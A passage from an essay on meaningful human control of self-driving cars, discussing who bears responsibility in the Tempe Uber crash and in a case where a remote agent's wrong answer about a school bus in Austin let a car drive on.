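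The person responsible does not have to be in control at the moment of the accident. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly but is still responsible for deciding to drink before driving. In the Tempe crash, responsibility traces back to Vasquez's decision to put her phone where she could look at it and to Uber's decision to have her work alone.

The two conditions do not guarantee good behaviour. A company that deliberately programmed its taxis to speed could meet both, and it would be easy to blame.

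The remote agent who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin is a harder case. The reason to wait was that children might be crossing. The bus's signals were active, yet the car drove on after the answer, so the car and agent together failed to respond to that reason. One failure does not show how often this happens, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable threshold of reliability. But the question was narrow. If the signals had been off while a child ran across the road, "No" would have been correct, and the child's safety would have depended on the car's own sensors.

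Tracing is also doubtful, because the agent and the engineers may each have had only part of the understanding it requires. The agent presumably knew that a wrong answer could endanger a child, but may not have known whether the car would act on that answer alone. The engineers who decided how much weight the car gives to an answer did know that, but may have regarded the decision about the bus as the agent's.

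Whether the agent deserves blame depends on facts that investigators have not yet published, such as how clear the picture was and how long the agent looked at it. An agent who only glanced at it carelessly would deserve some blame. But an agent who sees one scene for a few seconds has little control over the drive, and the company decides what to ask, what to show and what the car does with the reply. The company could meet the tracing condition by making a named manager responsible for those choices and telling agents exactly what a "No" will allow the car to do. It could also let agents answer "I can't tell" and have the car wait when they do.
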